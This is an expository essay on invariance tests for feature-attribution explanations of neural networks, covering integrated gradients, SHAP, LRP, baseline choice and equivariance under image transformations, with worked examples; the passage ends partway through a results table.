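# Invariance requirements as a test of whether an explanation tracks causally relevant features

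## What is being tested, and why would invariance count as evidence?

A neural network computes an output, such as a label for a photograph or the probability that a borrower defaults, from an input and many learned values called weights. Reading the weights reveals little about why the network gave a particular output, so researchers have built methods that produce an explanation, which is a list of the inputs or internal parts of the network on which the output supposedly depends. These methods do not agree well with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

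A network may well use evidence that no human would think of, so we can't choose between explanations by how sensible they look. Invariance requirements are one family of tests we can use instead. Each makes a change to the input, the data sample, the weights or the training run, and checks whether the explanation stays the same or changes as it should. It is not obvious that an explanation that meets these requirements correctly identifies what the network uses. To see why, it helps to start with a model small enough to check by hand.

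### Attributions in a two-feature model

Most of the explanations tested this way are attributions, which score each feature by its importance to an output. A feature here is either a part or property of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, or a direction in the model's internal state. For an image, the scores form a second image called a saliency map.

The model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 5 for the input x = (1, 3). The common methods score its two features as follows.

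- The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores are (2, 1).
- Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The scores are (2, 3).
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′, the reference input that stands for the features' absence, and multiplies by the distance covered: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. With the baseline (0, 0) the scores are (2, 3).
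- SHAP takes over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages the change in output when feature i joins a set S of features already present: φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S without i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. With zero for absence, the scores are again (2, 3).
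- Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks, whose layers hold grids of activations Aᵏ. It computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average slope of the class score over grid k and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, with no counterpart in a model of two numbers.

So even for a weighted sum, the methods differ on which feature comes first. All of them are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient gives the effect of a small nudge, while the other three that apply here divide up the difference between the model's output at this input and its output at zero. If the baseline is moved to (1, 0), integrated gradients returns (0, 3), because x₁ no longer differs from its reference value. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from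 a baseline of (1, 0). They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that users can't interpret a score without knowing them.

### Reliance on a feature, and effects in the world

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Setting a feature to a chosen value and rerunning the model is an intervention. In the example, setting x₁ to 0 changes the output from 5 to 3, so the model relies on x₁. An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports this reliance. Other papers word the definition differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behavior on a particular input, and notes that the many measures of it conflict. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026),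 a method in work on networks' internal parts counts as faithful if it identifies features with a causal link to the behavior, and interventions verify that link.

Whether a model relies on a feature depends on the input and the replacement value. In the model x₁x₂, for example, changing x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0 but a large effect when x₂ is 10. Changing one feature at a time can also miss reliance when either feature alone is enough to maintain the output. If a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, then at (1, 1) lowering either one alone leaves the output at 1, but lowering both reduces it.

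People use attributions instead of experimenting on the model directly largely because attributions take less computation. With d features, an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent features. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible in general beyond about 20 features, and a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

A model's reliance on a feature also differs from that feature's causal effect on the outcome in the world. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) used data from a marketing trial that randomly sent customers either an e-mail or nothing and recorded who then visited the shop's website. The researchers added a leaked column, made of the outcome plus some noise. A decision-tree model trained on this data told visitors from non-visitors almost perfectly, and SHAP ranked the leaked column first. That ranking correctly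 describes the model, but changing the column would not bring more people to the website. (The paper's own method for estimating effects in the world also gave the leaked column a large effect, so the distinction is harder to measure than to state.) SHAP can also give a low score to a variable that does affect the outcome. This happens when the variable acts only through a second one that the model has as an input.

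Everything below concerns reliance. An explanation that exposes a model's use of a leaked or spurious column is doing its job.

### What stays the same

The word "invariant" means unchanged by a given transformation, and in this literature it attaches to at least three different things.

Invariance can be a property of a model's output, of an explanation, or of the relation between a feature and an outcome. The output is invariant when, for example, a classifier gives the same label to a photograph and a brighter copy of it. The explanation is invariant when the saliency map is the same for both images. In 2x₁ + x₂, the relation between x₁ and the output is invariant because raising x₁ by one raises the output by two whatever the value of x₂, even though the output itself changes.

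A model's output and a faithful explanation of it need not change together. A model that outputs the larger of two numbers returns 3 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), but it relies on x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second, so a faithful explanation has to change even though the output doesn't. In the linear model, the output varies from input to input, but the gradient is correctly (2, 1) everywhere. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied training methods that steer a model away from a misleading shortcut. It found that one training objective could make models hold up better when the shortcut shifted while making their explanations less faithful, so in that study the quality of a model's explanations could not be inferred from how well it handled the shift.

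The most developed philosophical case for invariance concerns the relation between cause and effect. It comes from James Woodward, whose book *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causes through interventions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarizes the view, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. A generalization explains an outcome when it also gives the values the outcome would have taken under other conditions. It need not hold universally. Hooke's law, which gives a spring's restoring force from its extension, explains that force over a range of stretches, even though the law fails once the spring breaks.

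An earlier paper by Woodward (2000), *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, points out that almost any generalization survives some changes, so what matters is whether it survives interventions on its own variables. An intervention on a variable is a change that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that variable and is uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. That would have remained true had Mars been somewhere else or had China had a different leader, but nobody thinks that being in the pocket made the coins dimes. Similarly, low barometer readings go with storms under all sorts of background conditions, because falling air pressure causes both. Woodward's test is to set the reading directly, by letting a random number generator choose it and nailing the dial in place. The link between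 readings and storms then disappears.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, "intervention" is already a causal notion, so the definition is circular if it is meant to give the meaning of "cause". The circularity matters less for a neural network than for storms, because the experimenter can write a value into the computation and know that nothing else has changed.

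*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the idea into a statistical procedure. It needs data on an outcome Y and a set of candidate causes from several environments, for example ordinary measurements and measurements after experimenters have disabled some genes. For every subset S of the candidates, the procedure tests whether a single regression of Y on S, with the same coefficients and error distribution, fits all the environments. It returns Ŝ, the set of variables shared by every subset that passes.

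The guarantee is P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α, where S\* is the set of true direct causes and α is the error rate of the test. With α at 0.05, Ŝ includes a variable that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time. This holds because Ŝ can contain something outside S\* only if the test wrongly rejects S\*, which happens with probability at most α.

In return, the method assumes a lot. The basic version assumes that Y is a linear function of its causes, with the same coefficients in every environment, and that the error term is independent of those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. It also assumes that no environment acts on Y directly and that no hidden variable influences both Y and the candidate causes. Even then, the method may not find all the causes. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes the invariance test, so the intersection of the passing sets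 is empty and the method identifies no causes.

One of the paper's examples concerns two yeast genes. The activity of gene YMR321C varied more in the experimental data than in the ordinary data, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing just that gene survived. Peters and colleagues conclude only that the answer is either YPL273W or nothing, because another surviving set might omit it. They call the members of any surviving set "plausible causal predictors", but survival alone doesn't identify a cause, since every subset survives when there is a single environment and the data are normally distributed. The method identifies a gene as a cause only after ruling out every set that omits it.

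In a typical test of an explanation, someone adds a little noise to a photograph, recomputes the saliency map and finds that it has hardly changed. What stayed constant is the output of an explanation method, not a relation between a feature and an outcome. Nobody has intervened on the features that the map highlights or eliminated any rival maps. Neither Woodward's account nor the guarantee of Peters and colleagues covers this case. Connecting them to it requires a further premise, that the noise left the model's reliance on features unchanged. If that premise is true, two faithful explanations of the same type, with the same baseline, must agree. The premise is a claim about the model, and evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than the explanation.

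### The case for robustness

The best argument that robustness leads to faithfulness anyway is probably the one in Lee and colleagues' position paper. They imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine article *el*. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that one neuron controls the choice of *el*. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to males. Both readings fit every training sentence, and their predictions differ only on sentences about female doctors or males who aren't doctors. If one reading holds on those sentences and the other fails, it is hard to deny that this is evidence for the first.

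Lee and colleagues cite a study in which this problem occurred. A feature extracted from a language model's internal activity on chat-formatted text seemed to represent refusing a request, but it did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have been wrong about the model, and testing the feature on a different type of text exposed the error.

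From this they argue that a robust interpretation should help uncover causally faithful explanations, and that conclusions shared by several robust interpretations deserve particular trust. The empirical support for this is thin. They cite one paper, by Yin and colleagues in 2021, as evidence that robustness is an effective criterion, and they acknowledge that the stability of interpretations could vary a lot with the criterion of faithfulness. They also write that falsifiability and reproducibility are "necessary but not sufficient". In the translation example, both readings count as reproducible, and it takes their different predictions about new sentences to choose between them.

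That concession seems right, and it shows why the example is persuasive. A thousand more sentences about male doctors would fit both readings, just as the barometer's link with storms holds whatever changes on Mars. The useful sentences are those for which the two readings predict different activations. Robustness to a change is good evidence when rival explanations predict different results, but close to no evidence when they all predict the same result, as they often will for small random noise.

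Explanations can also be made stable deliberately. As *φ-Table* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work, smoothing an explanation or training under an invariance constraint can make it less sensitive without keeping it faithful. If a developer has tuned a method to pass a stability test, passing is evidence of little more than successful tuning.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

If a faithful explanation must have some property, then an explanation that lacks it is not faithful. Unfaithful explanations can have the property too, so having it does not show that an explanation is faithful. The requirement is therefore a necessary condition for faithfulness but not a sufficient one, which only faithful explanations would meet.

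A failed invariance test does not conclusively refute an explanation. If a map changes after a change that was supposed to leave the model's reliance on features unaltered, either the map or that assumption is wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness and faithfulness as separate properties and points out that an explanation's sensitivity depends partly on the model's curvature. An accurate explanation of a sharply curved model may therefore have to change as the input changes.

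Passing an invariance test can still be evidence that an explanation is faithful, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often unfaithful explanations also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that faithful ones always pass. If 90 percent of unfaithful ones also pass, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If only 5 percent of them pass, it rises to about 95 percent. In general, invariance counts as evidence to the extent that an unfaithful explanation would have failed the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the minimum requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and gives as its example methods whose output stays the same after random weights replace the trained ones.

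The limiting case is a map that is the same for every input and every model, such as a uniform gray square. This map is perfectly stable but contains no information about any model. It stays the same if we add noise to the photograph, retrain the network, draw a new data sample, or re-encode the pixels. It even passes a test that requires the map to change with the input, by flipping when the image flips, because flipping a uniform square leaves it unchanged.

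A constant map would satisfy the stability axioms in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026), so for its impossibility results the paper also requires the explanation to respond to the model's behavior near the input. Where the model's output jumps, no explanation can both respond to the jump and remain stable, and those are the inputs where a user might most want to know what happened. Such a condition can also be too strong if it requires the explanation to change whenever the output changes. For example, the gradient of 2x₁ + x₂ is the same at every input and faithful at each of them. An explanation can be correct when it stays the same across inputs, but never when it stays the same across models that rely on different features.

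A set of tests therefore needs both cases where the explanation should stay the same and cases where it should differ. The table lists the main changes, how a faithful explanation should respond to each, and whether the gray square would pass the corresponding test.

| What changes | What a faithful explanation should do | Does a uniform map pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding of the input, with the model adjusted to compute the same outputs | Stay the same, provided the baseline changes encoding too | Yes |
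| The image flips or shifts, and the model's output does not depend on flips or shifts | Flip or shift with the image | Yes |
| The input, by a tiny amount | Change little, if the model's behavior nearby changes little | Yes |
| The training run or data sample | Stay the same where the new model relies on the same features | Yes |
| The weights, from trained to random values | Change | No |
| One feature, with the rest held fixed | Have scored the feature high if the output moves, low if it does not | No |

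## Should an explanation change when only the encoding of the input changes?

A grayscale image file can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0, without changing the picture. A network can work with either encoding once someone adjusts it to match. If an attribution ranks the pixels differently under the two encodings, the ranking depends on something that doesn't affect the model's output. To rule this out, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a requirement called input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. It requires an explanation to be exactly as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is.

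### A constant added to every input

Their test compares two networks. In the first, each neuron of the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds the neuron's weights and b is a constant called the bias. The second network takes inputs of the form x + m, where m is the same vector for every input. It has the same weights, but its first-layer biases are b − w·m. Each first-layer neuron then computes

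w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

which is what it computed in the first network. All later layers receive the same numbers, so the two networks give the same output for every image. The gradients also agree, because nudging a pixel has the same effect in both.

In the earlier example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at x = (1, 3), shifting the input by m = (−1, −1) gives (0, 2). The bias rises from 0 to 3 to compensate, so the output is still 5. The gradient is (2, 1) in both encodings, but gradient times input changes from (2, 3) to (0, 2). The first feature's score drops to zero, even though lowering that feature by one still lowers the output by two.

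Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network by changing the biases to suit pixel values between −1 and 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

Plain gradients gave identical saliency maps for the two networks. So did Guided Backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and PatternNet, which estimates the input pattern that excites each neuron. The maps differed for gradient times input and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, so both methods failed the test. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps over many noisy copies of an image, passed when that method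 passed and failed when it failed.

Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros and passed with a black image, defined as one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, but the lowest value means black in both.

That success depended on shifting every pixel equally. When m was a picture of a checkered box, the black baseline also failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map. To see why in the two-feature model, suppose that both features have a minimum of 0 and we lower only x₂ by one. The input becomes (1, 2), and the lowest value in the data is now −1, so the "black" baseline is (−1, −1). This corresponds to (−1, 0) in the old encoding, which isn't black, and the scores are (4, 3) instead of (2, 3).

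The shift can be chosen to make the explanation show a particular picture. Setting m = s/(∂f/∂x) − x at each pixel makes gradient times input return a desired map s. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a drawing of a cat, limiting the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared as the explanation of a digit in gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with both baselines. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it takes its reference point from covariances in the data, which don't change when a constant is added.

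### Shifting the baseline with the data

The obvious reply is that the two runs of integrated gradients compared the input with different baselines. In the worked example, the baseline (0, 0) in the new encoding is the point (1, 1) in the old one, where the output is 3. The scores (0, 2) correctly divide the difference between the output at the input, 5, and the output at this baseline, 3. The first feature gets 0 because its value matches the baseline.

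The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), already treated the choice this way. DeepLIFT also compares an input with a reference, and the paper advises users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" It also points out that gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zeros reference. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), written for geoscientists, argues that attribution is ill-defined without a specified baseline, even for very simple models.

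If the baseline is part of the question an explanation answers, re-encoding the data should re-encode the baseline too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting requirement affine scale invariance. If we shift or rescale a feature, and change the function and the baseline to match, the attributions should stay the same, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

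Integrated gradients meets this requirement for every constant shift if the baseline moves with the data. The distance from the baseline is unchanged, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and so is the gradient at each corresponding point along the path. The checkered box and the cat therefore disappear. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that, among methods that add up gradients along a path on which no feature reverses direction, only integrated gradients combines affine scale invariance with equal treatment of interchangeable features.

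So the reply successfully defends integrated gradients. The method failed on MNIST because the baseline was zero, or one uniform color, regardless of the encoding. The plain gradient passes the shift test but fails the broader one. If we measure x₁ in units a tenth as large, its value goes from 1 to 10 and the model becomes 0.2x₁ + x₂. The gradient is now (0.2, 1), which reverses the ranking of the two features, while integrated gradients from zero still gives (2, 3).

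Integrated gradients now passes with any baseline, though, so passing doesn't help anyone choose a baseline. In the two-feature model, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both pass but still give different scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a near-zero model output. For images they suggest black, but they acknowledge that an image of pure noise also carries no signal.

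The choice matters in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluated integrated gradients on 500 photographs with DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels, where higher is better. It came to 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. (Scores of this kind need a replacement value for the deleted pixels, so they raise the baseline question again.)

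Knowing what to shift is also a practical problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the man is the same and the two models are equivalent. Someone who receives only the coded table may not realize that zero means "male" in one version and "female" in the other.

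A baseline computed from the data avoids this. The average of each feature moves when the feature shifts, and using it as the baseline in the gender example gives the same score under both codings. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found a similar benefit in simulations where they knew each feature's true effect. Methods with a zero baseline tracked these effects less well when the data were not centered on zero, particularly when the effects were nonlinear, and using the average as the baseline largely fixed this. But Chen and colleagues note that the average gender is half female and half male, which describes nobody in the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about average states of a physical system that never occur.

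A nonlinear re-encoding can change an explanation even when the baseline is re-encoded too. For the model x₁x₂ at (2, 4) with the baseline (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (2.5, 4.5). If we store the base-2 logarithm of each feature instead, and adjust the model and baseline to match, it gives about (2.33, 4.67), because a straight line between the logarithms passes through different inputs. Shapley values with a single baseline are (2.5, 4.5) under both encodings, because they depend only on the model's outputs at combinations of the input and the baseline, and a one-to-one re-encoding of each feature doesn't change those outputs.

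When a re-encoding discards information, there is no reason to expect the explanation to stay the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed but grouped ages into 12 ranges and replaced each person's age with the median of their range. For one individual, age fell from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37. The model no longer receives the exact age, so this does not violate input invariance. It is still a concern for auditors, because a lender could use such a step to make age look unimportant without retraining the model.

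### Two networks that compute the same function

We can also keep the encoding fixed and change the inside of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical scores for two such networks. A network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function.

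If two networks give the same output for every input, then any intervention on a feature changes both outputs equally. By the definition of reliance, the networks rely on the same features, so their input attributions should be the same. But explanations of their internal parts should differ if those parts do.

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the function, and integrated gradients inherits this. LRP and DeepLIFT apply their own rules at each layer, so their scores can depend on how the computation is split into layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a recent version of LRP designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its rule for a product gives half of the score to each factor. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, x₃ therefore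 scores 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ but 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃).

- Computed as (x₁x₂)x₃, the product gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair x₁x₂, which splits it equally. The scores are (6, 6, 12).
- Computed as x₁(x₂x₃), it gives 12 to x₁ and 12 to the other pair. The scores are (12, 6, 6).

Setting any one of the three features to zero removes the entire 24, so neither ranking reflects a difference in what the model relies on. The researchers also trained small attention networks on MNIST and found that the scores from the two orders of multiplication were not fully correlated.

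Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how little the constant-shift test guarantees. The network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) outputs 1 at (3, 1), and raising x₂ from there lowers the output until it reaches zero. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless gives x₂ a score of zero at every input, because the signal that would reach x₂ is negative and the method discards it. A constant shift doesn't alter that signal, so the score is zero in both encodings. The method passes the test and is wrong about what the network relies on. (It also does badly when random weights replace the trained ones, which is a separate test.)

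### One function added to every logit

A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Many saliency methods explain the logit of the predicted class. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that the gradient of this logit can be changed to almost anything without changing the model's predicted probabilities. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of its denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function.

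Suppose class A has the logit 2x₁ + x₂ and class B has the logit x₂. The probability of A depends only on the difference between the logits, 2x₁, so x₂ has no effect on the classification. But the gradient of A's logit is (2, 1), which assigns x₂ some importance. Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the gradient (2, 6), which ranks x₂ above x₁.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted Grad-CAM heat maps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities.

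The altered network does have different logits, and the gradient correctly reflects them, but people usually want to know why the network chose a class, and a single logit doesn't determine that. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because (fᵢ + g) − (fⱼ + g) = fᵢ − fⱼ. The difference also equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ), so the probabilities determine it. In the example, its gradient is (2, 0) whatever g is. *Beyond Attention* (2026) explains such a difference for a model that diagnoses inflammatory bowel disease from gut bacteria, applying integrated gradients to the "disease" logit minus the "healthy" logit. With more than two classes, the user has to decide which alternative to compare against. Like the choice of baseline, this choice is part of the question.

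Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients look sensible in ordinary networks when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a logit partly measures how typical an image is of its class. In experiments on small photographs, gradients identified unimportant pixels better after training that strengthened this connection and worse after training that weakened it. If they are right, a convincing map of a dog may show what dogs look like rather than what made the network prefer "dog" to "wolf".

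Explaining logit differences protects only against changes that leave the probabilities exactly equal. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(kx), to a classifier's training loss changes the loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as kε in each input dimension, and kε has no upper limit as k grows. Adding the ripple to only one logit has the same effect on a logit difference. Integrated gradients is much less vulnerable because the ups and downs cancel along the path, so a ripple in a single feature can change that feature's score by at most 2ε.

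## Should a saliency map follow the image when it is flipped, shifted or rotated?

Flipping an image changes the picture but not the model, whereas a new encoding leaves the picture as it was. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog and its mirror image the same probabilities. The flip moves the dog's head to the other side, so a map that highlighted the head should now highlight it there. The saliency map should therefore be equivariant, meaning that it flips with the image, even though the model's output is invariant.

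If a model gives every image and its mirror image the same output, a map of the features it relies on should flip with the image. This follows from defining reliance on a feature as the effect of removing it. Blanking out a dog's ear and then flipping the photograph gives the same image as flipping first and then blanking the ear in its new position, so blanking the ear has the same effect on the output in both versions. The invariance must hold for images with the ear blanked out as well as for intact ones.

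Some explanations should stay the same when the input is shifted, because they don't refer to positions in it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the same reasoning to two such kinds. An example-based explanation scores training examples by their importance to a prediction. A concept-based explanation lists which human-defined concepts, such as a particular chemical group in a molecule, are present according to the model's internal state. If we shift a heartbeat recording in time and the model's output doesn't change, the important stretch of the recording should shift with it, but the most influential training recordings and the list of concepts should stay the same.

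### Scoring a four-pixel strip

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure both properties over a group G of transformations. A group includes the option of doing nothing, a way to undo each transformation, and the result of performing any two in a row. Writing gx for the transformed input and e(x) for its explanation, the scores are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s(e(gx), e(x))

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s(e(gx), g e(x)).

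Here |G| is the number of transformations and s measures similarity. For numerical scores, s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are the same up to a positive scale factor and 0 when they are orthogonal. For lists of categories, s is the share of entries that match.

A correct saliency map can score badly if it is tested for invariance instead of equivariance. Suppose a model adds up a strip of four pixels, and the strip can be shifted to the right, with pixels that leave the right end returning at the left. There are four such shifts, including the shift by zero. For this model, integrated gradients subtracts the baseline from the input, so with a black baseline the strip (3, 0, 0, 0) gets the map (3, 0, 0, 0). The map moves with the bright pixel under every shift, so its equivariance score is 1. Its invariance score is only 0.25, because the map stays the same only under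 the shift by zero.

With the baseline (0, 4, 0, 0), the method fails:

| Shift | Input | Map of the shifted input | Original map, shifted | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0, 0) | (3, −4, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, −4, 0) | −0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, −4, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, −4) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, −4, 0, 3) | (−4, 0, 0, 3) | 0.36 |

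The equivariance score is the average of the last column, 0.28. It is below 1 because the baseline has a bright pixel in a fixed place, even though the model treats all four pixels alike. Using a uniform baseline such as (1, 1, 1, 1) or shifting the baseline along with the strip brings the score back to 1.

### Which methods have a guarantee?

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for an invariant model, integrated gradients and similar methods are equivariant if the transformations leave the baseline unchanged and only rearrange the features. They prove the same for methods that replace one feature at a time. Flips, quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts with wraparound only rearrange pixels, but a rotation by 10 degrees blends several old pixels into each new one.

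The baseline can also move with the image, as it did on the strip. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proves that its variant of integrated gradients is equivariant under flips and quarter turns when the baseline moves this way. A baseline made by blurring the image moves with the image automatically, provided the blur is the same in all directions.

Example-based methods that work from the model's loss are invariant whenever the model is. Concept-based methods, and example-based methods that compare internal states, are guaranteed to be invariant only at layers whose state is invariant. In a convolutional network, the states of the early layers shift with the image, and only a later step that averages over positions removes the location.

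The experiments covered several kinds of data.

| Data | Model | Transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Convolutional network | Shifts in time |
| Molecules, mutagenic or not | Graph network | Renumbering the atoms |
| 3D objects, each as 1,000 points | Deep Set | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews | Bag-of-words network | Reordering the words |
| Small images of clothing | Convolutional network | Horizontal and vertical shifts |
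| Two sets of color photographs | Wide residual network | Quarter turns and reflections |

All the models except the residual networks are exactly invariant by design. On these models, Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients using randomly drawn baselines, and feature permutation, which replaces a feature with values from other inputs, were not reliably equivariant. Gradient SHAP once gave clearly different maps for an image of a T-shirt and a shifted copy, although the model gave both exactly the same probability. Loss-based example methods were invariant throughout, and the methods that use internal states were invariant only at invariant layers.

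These failures are unusually clear evidence against an explanation because the architecture rules out the usual alternative, that the model relies on different features after the image is transformed. Some of the failure may be due to chance, since two runs of Gradient SHAP can draw different baselines, but a user who runs the method once gets that error too.

### When a faithful map should break the symmetry

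Most image classifiers are only roughly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a residual network through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They also tested convolutional networks that kept position information in their last layers and learned from randomly shifted examples. Shifting the input barely changed these networks' predictions, but the attributions no longer moved properly with it.

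Crabbé and van der Schaar acknowledge that explanations of an imperfectly invariant model shouldn't be exactly equivariant, but they still expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to score highly on equivariance. That expectation seems too strong for gradients. Adding a small, rapid ripple such as 0.01·sin(1000x₁) to the model that sums four pixels leaves it almost invariant under shifts, but its slope in the first pixel then varies between −9 and 11, while the other three slopes stay at 1. This asymmetry in the gradient is correct, because a tiny change to the first pixel does have a different effect from the same change to another pixel.

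Their measure of the model's invariance, the cosine similarity between class probabilities, can also hide differences. If the probability of one of two classes rises from 99% to 99.9%, the similarity is above 0.9999 even though the odds have grown tenfold. A low equivariance score for a model that looks invariant by this measure could mean that the explanation method is poor, or that it has correctly detected an asymmetry too small to show in the predictions.

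Large asymmetries matter more in practice. A classifier of chest X-rays might rely on a hospital's label, but only when the label is in the upper left corner. Flipping the X-ray moves the label to the right, so the model stops relying on it. A map that followed the label to its new position would score well on equivariance but wrongly indicate that the model still relies on the label.

A saliency map can also easily be equivariant without describing a model at all. An edge detector marks places where neighboring pixels differ. Its marks move with the image, so its score under shifts with wraparound is 1. On the strip (3, 0, 0, 0) it returns (3, 3, 0, 0), giving the dark second pixel as much weight as the bright first one. It would return the same map for a model that ignored the strip.

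### Brightness changes and rotations of ordinary photographs

In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen tested explanations on changes that happen when people take pictures and that developers often apply to training images (data augmentation). The maps should stay the same when brightness, hue or saturation changes, and they should move with the image when it is rotated, scaled or shifted.

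They drew 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and kept the ones that each network classified correctly. They applied each kind of change at a range of strengths, wide enough that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end. At each strength they correlated the new map with the original, after moving the original in the same way where necessary. They summarized the correlations over the whole range and divided the result by the same summary for the predicted probability. A value of 1 means the maps were as stable as the predictions, and a lower value means they were less stable.

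These are some of the results for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, trained with strong augmentation:

| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
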